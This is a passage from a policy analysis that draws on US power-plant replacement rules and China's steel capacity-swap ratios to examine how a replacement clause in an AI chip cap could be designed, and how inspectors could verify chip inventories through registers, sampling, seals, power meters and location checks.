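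Taken literally, this could cover the replacement of leaky pipes, an example from the leading case, the Seventh Circuit's *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempts "routine" maintenance, repair and replacement. The exemption is valuable to owners because fitting modern pollution controls to an existing power plant costs roughly 20% of the plant's replacement value, according to EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-Attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2003).

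The case concerned Port Washington, a Wisconsin Electric Power Company plant near Milwaukee whose five coal-fired units had started up between 1935 and 1950. By the 1980s the air heaters had deteriorated and several steam drums had cracked, one so badly that the company shut that unit down. The company had planned to retire the plant in stages, in 1992 and 1999, but now proposed to replace the worn parts over four years so that the plant could run at its full original capacity until 2010.

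EPA decided that the work at Port Washington was not routine. EPA's *Applicability of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and New Source Performance Standards* (1988) weighs the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work to reach "a common-sense finding", and all five factors counted against the plant. The work was large, it was meant to keep the plant running for another 20 years, and EPA could find no comparable renovation at any American power station. The work cost $70.5 million, according to the case summary in ELR's *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). The appeals court agreed with EPA and warned that the company's reading would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" from the standards.

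A physical change counts as a modification only if it increases emissions, so the two sides also argued over the baseline for measuring that increase. One set of standards is based on emissions per hour. The company wanted to compare the renovated plant with the plant as originally designed, which would have helped it show no increase. The court compared it with the worn-out plant of the late 1980s, and on that basis hourly emissions would rise at three of the five units.

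The permit programme is based on emissions per year, which depend on how much the plant runs. EPA had assumed that the renovated units would run continuously, and the court rejected that assumption for "like-kind replacements". EPA recalculated in a letter to the company later in 1990. Port Washington had used about 40% of its capacity in the late 1970s, 27% in 1983–84 and less than 10% by 1988–89, and the company expected to use 42% after the work. EPA used 1983–84, before anyone discovered the cracks, as the baseline. It found a significant increase only in nitrogen oxides, so the company needed a permit for that pollutant alone. EPA credited the company's planned switch to lower-sulphur fuel on condition that the promise became legally enforceable.

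A clause on chips would face the same choice of baseline. If 10,000 of an owner's 100,000 H100s have failed and the owner replaces them with identical H100s, capacity is unchanged from its original level but 11% higher than just before the replacement. Port Washington also shows that renewed equipment tends to be used more. The company expected to run the plant more than four times as much as in 1988–89, although it was not adding to the plant's design capacity.

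### Routine for one plant or for the whole industry

The five-factor test leaves open whether work must be routine at the plant in question or merely common in the industry, and the answer can decide a case. In 2007 a federal court in Wisconsin held that a project done fewer than three times in a unit's life is not frequent enough to be routine, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The court also gave weight to whether the company had paid for the work from its maintenance budget.

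Few replacements of major parts would pass that test, and power companies prefer to look at how common a replacement is across the industry. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, found 98 replacements of economisers, which recover heat from a boiler's exhaust, in a sample of 202 generating units. If the sample covers the units' whole lives, that is about one replacement for every two units over their lifetimes. A power company could conclude from these figures that the work is ordinary for the industry, while EPA could conclude that it is rare for any one unit.

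EPA won another such case, *United States v. Louisiana Generating*, in 2012. The court applied all five factors to the replacement of reheaters, which heat steam again between stages of a turbine. Jaffe (2012), an environmental lawyer, called the decision thorough but was not fully convinced, because the outcome depended on this same choice of comparison.

An exemption for "routine replacement" in a cap on chips would permit the growth that the cap was meant to stop if courts judged what was routine by industry practice. Cloud companies routinely replace whole fleets, nearly always with faster chips. If courts looked instead at how often the individual chip had been replaced, the exemption would cover almost nothing, because a chip is replaced only once.

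### Parts that serve the same purpose

In 2003 EPA tried to replace much of this argument with a fixed rule. Owners complained that they could not tell in advance what was routine, and EPA estimated that they waited a year on average for an official answer. Some patched up old parts instead of replacing them. Under the new rule, a replacement would automatically count as routine if it met these conditions:

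- The new component was identical to the old one or "functionally equivalent", which meant that it "serves the same purpose".
- The work cost no more than 20% of the replacement value of the process unit, which at a coal plant runs from the coal-handling equipment to the chimney.
- The work did not change the unit's basic design parameters.
- The unit stayed within its existing legal limits on emissions.

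The definition of equivalence was very broad. An owner could replace a coal pulveriser with a different type, or an analogue controller with a more precise digital one, even if analogue models were still on sale. EPA argued that technology keeps changing and that owners often cannot buy the old model. This is even truer of AI chips. A replacement was not equivalent if it let a factory make a product that it could not have made before from the same materials. By that standard, a chip with enough extra memory to run a model that the old chip could not run might not be equivalent, even if it calculated no faster.

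The design parameters were supposed to prevent large upgrades. The owner of a power plant could choose to measure either input, as heat and fuel per hour, or output, as electricity and steam. Efficiency was expressly not a design parameter, so an owner who chose the input measure could get more electricity from the same fuel.

This is reasonable for a coal plant, because pollution depends largely on how much fuel the plant burns. But it would defeat a cap on computing in a data centre, because an owner who chose electrical power as the design parameter could switch from H100s to GB300s and gain about 60% in capacity, the same gain as under a limit in megawatts. The chips serve the same purpose, and the gain would count as efficiency. The phrase "substantially equivalent equipment" in the data-centre rules written for Paris, Texas, creates the same loophole.

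EPA had consulted on a cost limit of up to 50%. Some commenters wanted 50%, others 5% or 25%, and one proposed 0.1–1% for power companies. EPA chose 20% partly because it estimated that the Port Washington project had cost 22–29% of the plant's replacement value. A 20% limit would therefore not automatically have exempted work that a court had already found was not routine. But environmental groups pointed out that, of 14 projects at issue in EPA's own enforcement case against the TVA, 13 had cost less than 4%. EPA replied that such projects should be exempt in future if they met the rule's conditions.

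The 20% limit applied to each project, with no limit over time. An owner could replace a fifth of a unit at a time and have an almost entirely new one after five projects. Several commenters objected, and one suggested capping the total at 50% over any five years. EPA rejected a running total because a company has to know before it starts work whether it needs a permit. The rule required owners to add related projects together, but projects were not related merely because they took place during the same shutdown.

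EPA's objection to a running total is weaker for chips, because the owner of a data centre can add up past replacements before ordering the next batch, and a regulator could require approval in advance.

### Why the court struck the rule down

New York, many other states and several environmental groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) suspended the rule two days before it was due to take effect in December 2003. The court struck it down in March 2006 in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency*, relying mainly on the word "any" in the statute's phrase "any physical change".

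EPA argued that "physical change" has several possible meanings and that an agency with technical expertise may choose among them. The court agreed that the phrase has several meanings but held that the word "any" covers all the ordinary ones. Both sides agreed that replacing equipment is a physical change in everyday language. Congress had set one limit, that the change must increase emissions, and the court held that EPA could not ignore the word "any" by adding other limits based on cost or function.

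The judges also objected that EPA's rule would have let many plants replace equipment and pollute considerably more without any review, because those plants emit less than their legal maximum. EPA had suggested that more efficient equipment might lower emissions overall, but the court held that this could not override the wording of the Act. The court left room for an exception for trivial increases, but EPA had not relied on one.

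After the ruling, a replacement's effect on emissions mattered more than its price or purpose. Under this part of the Act, an owner may replace any amount of equipment if emissions do not rise, but even a cheap part can trigger the requirements if the work is not routine and raises emissions by more than a trivial amount. A chip clause could work the same way by defining an upgrade as any increase in a stated measure of computing capacity.

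EPA already offered another way to avoid the argument about equivalence, which was to limit the emissions of a whole plant. An owner who accepts such a limit can change equipment, or even add new units, without a new federal construction permit, as long as the plant's total emissions stay below the limit. A cap on a data centre's total processing performance would work the same way, and inspectors would not need to decide whether one chip was equivalent to another.

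### Whether the exemption kept old plants running

Port Washington is good evidence that replacement can prolong a plant's life, since the company itself said it needed the renovation to keep operating past the planned retirement dates. However, the case shows little about the exemption, because the project did not qualify for it. The TVA's sample shows that owners often replaced large components, but not how many plants would have closed if those replacements had been forbidden.

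There is also evidence that the exemption was too narrow to protect every old plant. In a 2002 report to the president, EPA concluded that New Source Review had delayed or stopped projects that would have made existing power plants more reliable or efficient. EPA also commissioned case studies in six other industries. These found that routine replacements generally do not increase emissions, but the studies relied on a limited survey of industry representatives. Much of the pressure to widen the exemption came from companies that would benefit from the change.

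Owners have to pay for modern pollution controls when they build a new plant, but may avoid them by repairing an old one. This gives them a reason to keep old plants running, though the size of the effect is less clear. A chip cap that was stricter on new data centres than on existing ones would likewise make old sites more valuable and encourage owners to renew them piece by piece.

### China's ratios for steel

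China's replacement rules are meant to shrink its steel industry. A steelmaker that wants a new furnace must show which old capacity will close. The 2021 measures from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法*, define the replacement ratio as capacity retired divided by capacity built. At 1.25:1, a company has to retire 1.25 million tonnes of annual capacity to build 1 million.

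The table gives the general minimum ratios, with figures from Caixin's *China's new steel rules test limits of industrial decarbonization* (2026), Fastmarkets' *China's stricter steel capacity swap ratios to cool overheated raw materials markets* and SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT issues more strict capacity replacement policy for steel industry* (2026).

| Rules issued | Regions with the worst air pollution | Rest of China |
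|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25:1 | 1:1 |
| 2021 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 |
| 2026 | 1.5:1 | 1.5:1 |

A 2017 revision gave better terms to electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap and pollute less than coal-based blast furnaces. The draft 2021 rules let some of these furnaces replace older equipment at a ratio of 1:1, Argus reported. The draft also set easier ratios for large mergers, at 1.25:1 in the polluted regions and 1.1:1 elsewhere. The 2026 rules raise the minimum for mergers to 1.25:1 everywhere.

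Between 2017 and 2024, according to Caixin, officials approved about 318 million tonnes of new capacity in converters, which turn molten iron into steel, and 128 million tonnes in electric furnaces. They also approved about 400 million tonnes in blast furnaces, which make the iron. If every converter and electric furnace project had met a ratio of 1.25:1, companies would have had to retire about 560 million tonnes of capacity to build the new 446 million, a net cut of more than 110 million.

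Those figures come from approved plans, so they measure rated capacity. They do not show how much companies built, or how much steel the retired furnaces had been making.

### Credit for furnaces that had stopped

The ratio compares how much steel furnaces can make in theory, but actual output depends on how much they run. Suppose a company builds a furnace rated at 1 million tonnes a year and runs it at 90% of capacity. The table shows the change in total steel output, in tonnes a year, based on how heavily the company had used the furnaces it closed.

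| Use of the old furnaces | Change in output at 1.25:1 | Change in output at 1.5:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −225,000 | −450,000 |
| 60% | +150,000 | 0 |
| Idle | +900,000 | +900,000 |

Output falls only if the ratio is greater than the new furnace's rate of use divided by the old one's. If the old furnaces are already idle, no ratio is high enough, because closing them removes no steel from the market.

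Chinese companies used this opening. Caixin reports that some projects retired idle or little-used furnaces and replaced them with more productive plants, so cuts in nominal capacity did not always reduce output. In 2021 the ministry also admitted, in a statement quoted by Fastmarkets, that the 2017 ratio was "a bit low" and that this had made it hard to limit the growth of steel output. Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (May 2026) described loopholes that had let capacity persist or even expand.

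The government has also had to limit output directly. It ordered national cuts in crude steel production in 2021 and 2022, and its plan for 2025–26 continues the policy, according to S&P Global China Ratings' *稳增长工作方案出台，钢铁行业会好转吗？* (2025). These cuts suggest the ratios were not controlling output, though falling demand and low prices gave the government a reason to cut production regardless of the ratios.

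A replacement ratio above one-for-one clearly reduced the capacity companies were entitled to on paper, but there is little sign that it reduced real capacity by as much, and in some projects it plainly did not. There is better evidence that it modernised steel plants. Caixin judges that the policy did more to renew plants than to cut the industry's carbon emissions, because most of the new capacity still burned coal.

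The ministry has gradually narrowed what counts as a retirement. Its 2021 measures accepted only equipment on a list that provincial governments and the national regulator of state-owned companies had filed with the central government in 2016, or equipment built lawfully in or after that year. The list stopped owners from inventing old furnaces, or reviving unrecorded ones, in order to claim credit for closing them. The measures also excluded:

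- capacity that the government had already ordered closed under its campaign against overcapacity
- closures for which the owner had received a subsidy
- illegal low-grade steelmaking and outdated equipment
- foundries and other furnaces outside the steel industry
- the capacity of "zombie" companies that nobody had restructured or liquidated.

The first two exclusions prevent double counting by stopping owners from using closures that were going to happen anyway to get permission to build. The last exclusion left a gap, because a failed company's furnaces could apparently earn credit after restructuring or liquidation. Under the stricter 2026 rules, the capacity of zombie companies counts as long idle and cannot support any new furnace, according to the ministry's explanation in China Electronics News' *提升产能治理精准化水平，加快促进钢铁行业减量提质* (2026).

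A chip clause would need a similar rule for broken and unused chips. Its replacement ratio would also have to account for speed, since even retiring 2.5 old H100s for each new GB300 only keeps computing capacity constant.

### Buying and selling the right to build

A Chinese company that closed a furnace could sell another steelmaker the right to build the replacement. The economic advantage of such trade is that production can move to the companies that value it most while total rated capacity falls.

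But buyers look for the cheapest furnace to retire, which is usually one that makes little or no steel. Trading therefore tends to direct credits towards idle capacity, where the replacement ratio does least to reduce production. Owners could also split one closure among several projects or resell the quota repeatedly, which makes it harder for officials to trace a new furnace back to an old one. Caixin reports that the 2026 rules tighten oversight of idle, split and repeatedly traded quotas to keep them tied to real production.

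The new rules end most of this trade. Companies may keep trading capacity for two years, until about mid-2028. After that, capacity can move between companies only through a genuine merger. PolicyCN's *new steel rules sunset capacity trading, push consolidation* describes this as the main break with the earlier system.

Mergers also qualify for the lower ratio of 1.25:1, so companies have a reason to fake them. The ministry's definition requires a real change of control. It excludes mergers within the same group and cases where a company divides its own workshops among several new firms and then merges them again.

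The ministry has also tried to stop a form of substitution. Stainless-steel makers melt alloys in induction furnaces, which can also make ordinary steel outside the permitted capacity. The 2026 rules require the number and size of these furnaces to match the needs of the company's main steelmaking equipment. An AI agreement would face the same problem with chips that an owner described as spares or as equipment for another kind of computing.

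### The suspension of 2024 and unused approvals

In August 2024 the ministry halted the whole replacement system. From 23 August no province could announce a new replacement plan, and any plan announced after that date would count as illegal new capacity, according to *how did the blast furnace capacity change* by SMM, a Chinese metals-information company. SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT suspends steel capacity replacement* reported that the ministry cited poor implementation, weak supervision and rules that no longer suited the industry.

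The halt did not affect projects already approved. Market participants told S&P Global (2024) that it came too late, because capacity already exceeded demand and more approved plants were due to start between late 2024 and 2026. Officials had granted most of the approvals years earlier, with a peak in 2017–19. A freeze on new chip approvals would have the same weakness if owners already had permission to replace most of their stock.

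The ministry published stricter rules in draft in October 2025 (MIIT's *Implementation Measures for Capacity Replacement in the Steel Industry*, 2025) and in final form on 18 May 2026. New plans now expire after 24 months unless the company has completed its environmental, energy and carbon reviews and started construction. The ministry explained that many companies had announced plans but never begun work, and that these old plans would undermine the higher ratio if they stayed valid indefinitely.

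Steelmakers that announced plans before the suspension have 24 months from the date the new rules took effect to start building. A steelmaker with a plan from 2023 can start as late as 2028, presumably at the lower ratio it originally agreed. But if it changes the furnaces, their capacity, the company building them or the province, it must draw up a new plan under the 2026 rules. If an owner has divided up a retirement, any part not yet assigned to a specific project lapses after the same 24 months.

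An expiry date limits how many replacement rights owners can save for a sudden expansion. China's expiry period for steel mills would be far too long for chips, because an owner with a prepared building can install a new fleet within months. The Chinese deadline also applies to the start of construction, so a steelmaker that begins on time can add its new capacity after the deadline.

Caixin reported that nearly a month after the 2026 rules took effect, no company had announced an entirely new replacement plan. The higher ratio may be discouraging construction, but so may weak demand. OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* estimates that world steel demand fell by 2.6% in 2025, its fourth yearly fall in a row, and expects the long decline in China's demand to continue. Steelmakers with too few customers have little reason to build at any ratio. AI companies in 2026 are short of chips,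 so they would press much harder against a replacement ratio than China's steelmakers recently have.

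## What monitoring a replacement clause requires

An official who approves a steel swap in China inspects a few large furnaces, while a chip inspector may have to track tens of thousands of small units from the factory to the data hall and out again. A single exchange, in which a company with 100,000 H100s replaces one of them with a GB300, illustrates most of the work involved.

### The starting inventory

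The inspector first needs a reliable list of the company's chips, with the model and location of each. If the list includes chips that do not exist, the company can claim to retire those and install real ones.

A government can require owners to register every chip and report each sale, move and retirement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate such a register as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up. All their estimates are rough, and they have low confidence in most of them. They also assume as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

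For a replacement clause, the register also has to record each chip's memory and whether it works. Otherwise an owner could switch from H100s to H200s undetected, or trade in dead chips as if they worked.

Serial numbers are weak evidence of what is in the rack. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three people accused of diverting AI servers to China and staging dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Fortune (2026) reported that there were allegedly thousands of these dummies and that they later also fooled a Commerce Department audit.

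An inspector can guard against this by having the owner switch on a chip and run a short calculation the inspector brings. The time it takes indicates the chip's speed, and a large enough set of data tests its memory. As a further check, the chip could use a built-in secret key to sign a message that outsiders can verify. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a government with physical access to the chip.

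### Checking a sample

At ten minutes each, testing all 100,000 chips would take one person about eight years of full-time work, while testing 300 would take 50 hours.

Suppose 1,000 of the listed chips, or 1%, are missing. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is there, so the chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap with a probability of about 95%. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula for a sample in which nobody checks the same item twice:

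P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

Here n is the number of items on the list, k the number of bad ones, m the number checked, and C(n, m) the number of ways to choose m items from n. For this example the formula gives 95.1%.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
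| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |

Sampling detects large gaps well but often misses small ones. Missing a small gap may be acceptable at a single site. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 1,000 missing H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement permits, in 29 days, while 100 would need more than nine months.

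A sample of 300 chips is too small for a whole country. If a country has 5 million chips, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of detecting that 1% were missing, but 1% is 50,000 chips. To have the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips, they would need to check about 15,000.

A gap may also have an innocent cause, such as someone moving a chip and forgetting to update the register. If one entry in a thousand contains an innocent mistake, about a quarter of 300-chip inspections will find at least one. Inspectors would need to investigate each gap and perhaps draw a second sample before accusing anyone of cheating.

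Checking chips in the register does not reveal chips missing from it, which matter more under a cap. The inspector therefore needs a second sample, drawn from rack positions, to check whether the chips found there are in the register. The arithmetic is the same for both samples, but the second requires access to every room.

### Retiring the old chip

When the company offers an H100 for retirement, the inspector has to match it to its entry in the register. Nvidia sells a tool called Fleet Intelligence that reports which chips a customer has and where they are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it has been generally available since May 2026 and works with the H100's generation, Hopper, as well as with Blackwell and Rubin. But its cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine covers only Blackwell and Rubin, so inspectors most need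 to check the older chips by hand, and owners would normally retire those first.

The inspector must also determine whether the chip works. A test can prove that it does, but a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, badly connected or deliberately disabled. This uncertainty matters most under a rule that lets owners replace only failed units, and less under terms like those of License Exception RPL, which leave owners little to gain from falsely reporting a failure.

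Removal is easier to observe. Cameras can cover the racks, and inspectors can check everything that passes through the doors, a method known as portal monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think that ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them, and that this would take less than two years to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already works this way on a large scale, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

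The chip is then either destroyed or put in sealed storage. If it is destroyed, an inspector has to come only once, to supervise the destruction and certify the result. Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends a waiting period before owners eliminate old chips. This would give inspectors time to pick a sample and examine it, but someone would have to guard the chips in the meantime. If the company retires 25,000 H100s a year and each waits 60 days, about 4,100 will be waiting on any given day.

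Storing chips under seal lets the owner keep them as spares or resell them later, but inspectors have to keep monitoring them. H100s usually come eight to a server, so sealing every server in a fleet of 100,000 chips would take 12,500 seals, more than half as many as the IAEA uses worldwide. Sealing whole rooms or containers would take far fewer. A broken seal shows that someone has opened the room or container, but the owner could still put the chips back to work within weeks.

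### The new chip and the new total

The inspector has to establish where the GB300 chip came from and what it can do. Otherwise, an owner could install an unregistered chip and keep the registered one in reserve.

Tracking chips from the factory is practical because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and that only three companies produce that memory. They judge that inspectors could follow every new chip through testing and packaging to its data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. China's chipmakers supply fewer chips, but they would have to accept the same monitoring.

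Factory records identify the chip model, and independent tests of a few units can confirm its speed and memory. The US rule on H200 exports to China already requires such tests.

The last step is to update the total. The company still has 100,000 chips, but its capacity has risen by the equivalent of one and a half H100s. Under a cap on TPP, the inspector would have to see two more H100s retired before the company could switch on the GB300 chip.

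### Power meters and satellites

Inspectors can do some of this work without entering the building. A power meter is the simplest tool, but it can miss an upgrade. If a company were halfway through replacing its H100s with GB300 chips within its existing 137 megawatts, it would have 50,000 H100s and 32,300 GB300s, and the meter would read the same as before. Scher and Thiergart warn that comparing a site's power draw with its declared chips is difficult when old and new models are mixed, as they normally are during replacement.

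An energy meter gives inspectors an upper bound on computing capacity, but that bound rises whenever a more efficient chip goes on sale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that inspectors could fit to existing chips and that would report energy use and any attempt to tamper with them.

Satellites are useful for finding data centres, but not for seeing what is in them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), because the cooling equipment is too large for an ordinary building of the same size. One automated classifier found every such site in its sample but missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s uses cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

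Satellite images might show a hall's first conversion from air to liquid cooling, if the owner adds equipment outside. They would probably not show a later change from Blackwell to Rubin, which uses the same type of rack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly describes remote methods in general as a valuable start but limited against deliberate concealment. On-site inspections give more assurance, but countries have to agree to them.

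### Location checks and checks on use

A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. Nvidia's software measures this kind of delay instead of using GPS, The Decoder reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

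That is accurate enough to detect many chips smuggled to another country, but not a chip moved from a data hall to a nearby warehouse. A chip without power cannot respond, so a missing response doesn't show whether the chip was destroyed, stored or stolen.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool for Commerce Department audits, and would visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs, which the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept as neutral.

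The chip industry has disputed whether wider tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this account. Its new requirement for cloud companies weakens the association's objection, at least for customers who cooperate.

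Inspectors can also check what chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) works out how many chips they would need to examine if each one occasionally saved a snapshot of the model it was training. For example, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days would occupy about 965 of a company's 100,000 H100s. If each of those 965 chips had saved at least one snapshot, examining the records of 300 chips chosen at random from the 100,000 would find the run with a probability of nearly 95%. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure records of this kind would take one to five years to develop and introduce.

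Such checks do little to enforce a replacement clause. A company that served the same customers on faster chips would pass them, even if its capacity had more than doubled. Billing records are more useful, because cloud companies already log which type of chip each customer uses and for how many hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers these records usable today. However, they do not cover machines that a company runs for itself.

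The table shows what each method detects when an owner exchanges chips at an existing site. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates, except for the entries on billing and power, which follow Ansari.

| Method | Detects a change in chip count | Detects a change in capacity | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers | Yes, if owners report truthfully | Yes, if it lists models | Under 1 year |
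| Inspection of chip factories | New chips only | New chips only | Under 1 year |
| Site inspection with tests | Yes | Yes | Available now, given access |
| Portal monitoring | Yes | Only if inspectors identify the model | Under 2 years |
| Cloud billing records | Partly | Yes, for rented chips | Available now |
| Power metering | Only if demand changes | Only if demand changes | Available now, as a rough check |
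| Satellite images | No | No | Under 1 year |
| Location checks | Only if a registered chip has moved far | No | 2–4 years |
| Snapshots of training | No | No | 1–5 years |

Seals and cameras without inspectors at the entrance fall between these entries. They can show that someone has moved a server, but a camera cannot show which chips are inside a closed server.

### Warehouses and empty halls

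A pre-planned expansion can start well before anyone installs a chip. Boxed chips draw no power and give off no heat, so the only way to know about them is to track them from the factory. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 150,000 chips to a company whose register lists 100,000 in use and 10,000 destroyed. The other 40,000 should be in storage, where inspectors can count them, and the company has to explain any that are missing.

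This calculation works only if the manufacturer's records cover every chip and inspectors can follow later sales. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips continuously until owners install them at declared sites, which would reveal a stockpile but not limit its size.

Buildings are easier to watch because they take two or three years to finish. Epoch AI has mapped many of the largest AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. An inspector can compare a site's power connection with its present use. If the company's site draws 137 megawatts but its connection can supply 349 megawatts, it has room for another 100,000 GB300 chips. Spare power shows how large an increase in chips the owner could make, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a delayed order or a later phase of building.

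Inspectors who monitor both stored chips and spare power can estimate how many chips an owner could switch on within a month. They learn little from either figure alone. An owner with a warehouse full of chips but no spare power, or a powered hall but no chips, would need time to obtain what is missing, so inspectors would have more warning than if the owner had both.

### Inspection intervals

Scher and colleagues propose updating the register every 90 days. At the pace AWS and Nvidia plan, an owner could replace 100,000 chips in five weeks, so the whole replacement could start and finish between two updates.

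If the owner kept the old H100s running beside the new GB300s, it would have 350,000 H100-equivalents for the remaining 55 days, enough for about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than any known training run had used when the draft appeared. A power meter would reveal this because the site's demand would rise from 137 to 349 megawatts, but it would not detect a faster fleet that stayed within the site's original power supply.

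Weekly visits would help, but at the same pace the owner could install about 19,000 GB300 chips between two visits. Even if the owner retired as many H100s, its capacity would rise by almost 30% before the next visit. Inspecting each batch before the owner switches it on would avoid this problem. The draft comes close to that, with 14 days' notice of every transfer and continuous inspection at declared sites.

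How much notice inspectors give also matters, since an owner can move a few racks in a day. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to be protected against diversion, and would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording permits inspections on a predictable schedule, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, was reading the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

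Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The act, which is not yet law, would build experience with chip audits abroad but would not cover chips that American companies install in the United States.

### How ready the technology is

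Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that much of the technology for checking how chips are used does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for governments to check one another. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, and could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three rely on security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

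Estimates of the effort vary widely. When the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on verification hardware, their estimates ranged from tens of millions of dollars, with production at scale in two years, to "total impossibility". Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's stock. If work started now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Scher and colleagues hope to save time by fitting security devices to existing chips, which they think could take one or two years once a design is ready.

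These long delays are a bigger problem for limits on training than for a replacement clause. To enforce a replacement clause, inspectors need to know which chips an owner has, but not what each chip is calculating. They can find out by visiting, testing a sample of chips and checking factory records. Ansari's standard for security also suits the task. It requires equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear seals do, rather than unbreakable equipment.

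Staff would be a large part of the cost. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so the same arrangement would require about 700 to 2,700 inspectors. Many of those data centres have no AI chips, but the estimate dates from 2023 and companies have built many more data centres since.

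Replacing chips can improve monitoring. If owners replace a quarter of their chips each year, a new security feature will reach the entire stock four years after manufacturers add it. A ban on replacement would keep the least secure chips running, and inspectors would have to continue checking them by hand.

### Trade secrets and military sites

Companies will object that a register reveals how much computing power they have, how quickly they are upgrading and where a thief or an enemy could find it. The UN board recognises that governments share this concern, because even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal their strategy.

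Inspectors do not need to see the code, data and models that companies guard most closely, or the whole register. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes a system in which the owner first commits to every entry, which prevents later changes, and then reveals only a random selection. No single party has to be trusted to make that selection. Revealing 300 of 100,000 entries would expose 0.3% of the register.

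The owner would still have to disclose its total capacity, because that is what the cap limits. Inspectors on site could also learn more than they need to, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could compromise sensitive information. A company can reduce that risk by supervising visits and running the tests on machines it has cleared of customers' work.

Military sites are harder to monitor because governments will not let foreign inspectors walk through a data centre that runs intelligence or weapons systems. But exempting these sites would let a country put its fastest chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites.

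A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles offers a partial model. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile factory, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. At a military data centre, inspectors could similarly count the racks going in and out, and a power meter would limit how many could run. If inspectors could also test each new batch outside the gate, they would know its capacity without seeing how it was used. But they would have to take the starting inventory largely on trust.

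### Chips made before the register

A register works best for chips that enter it at the factory, but millions were sold before any register existed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They think a country might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult.

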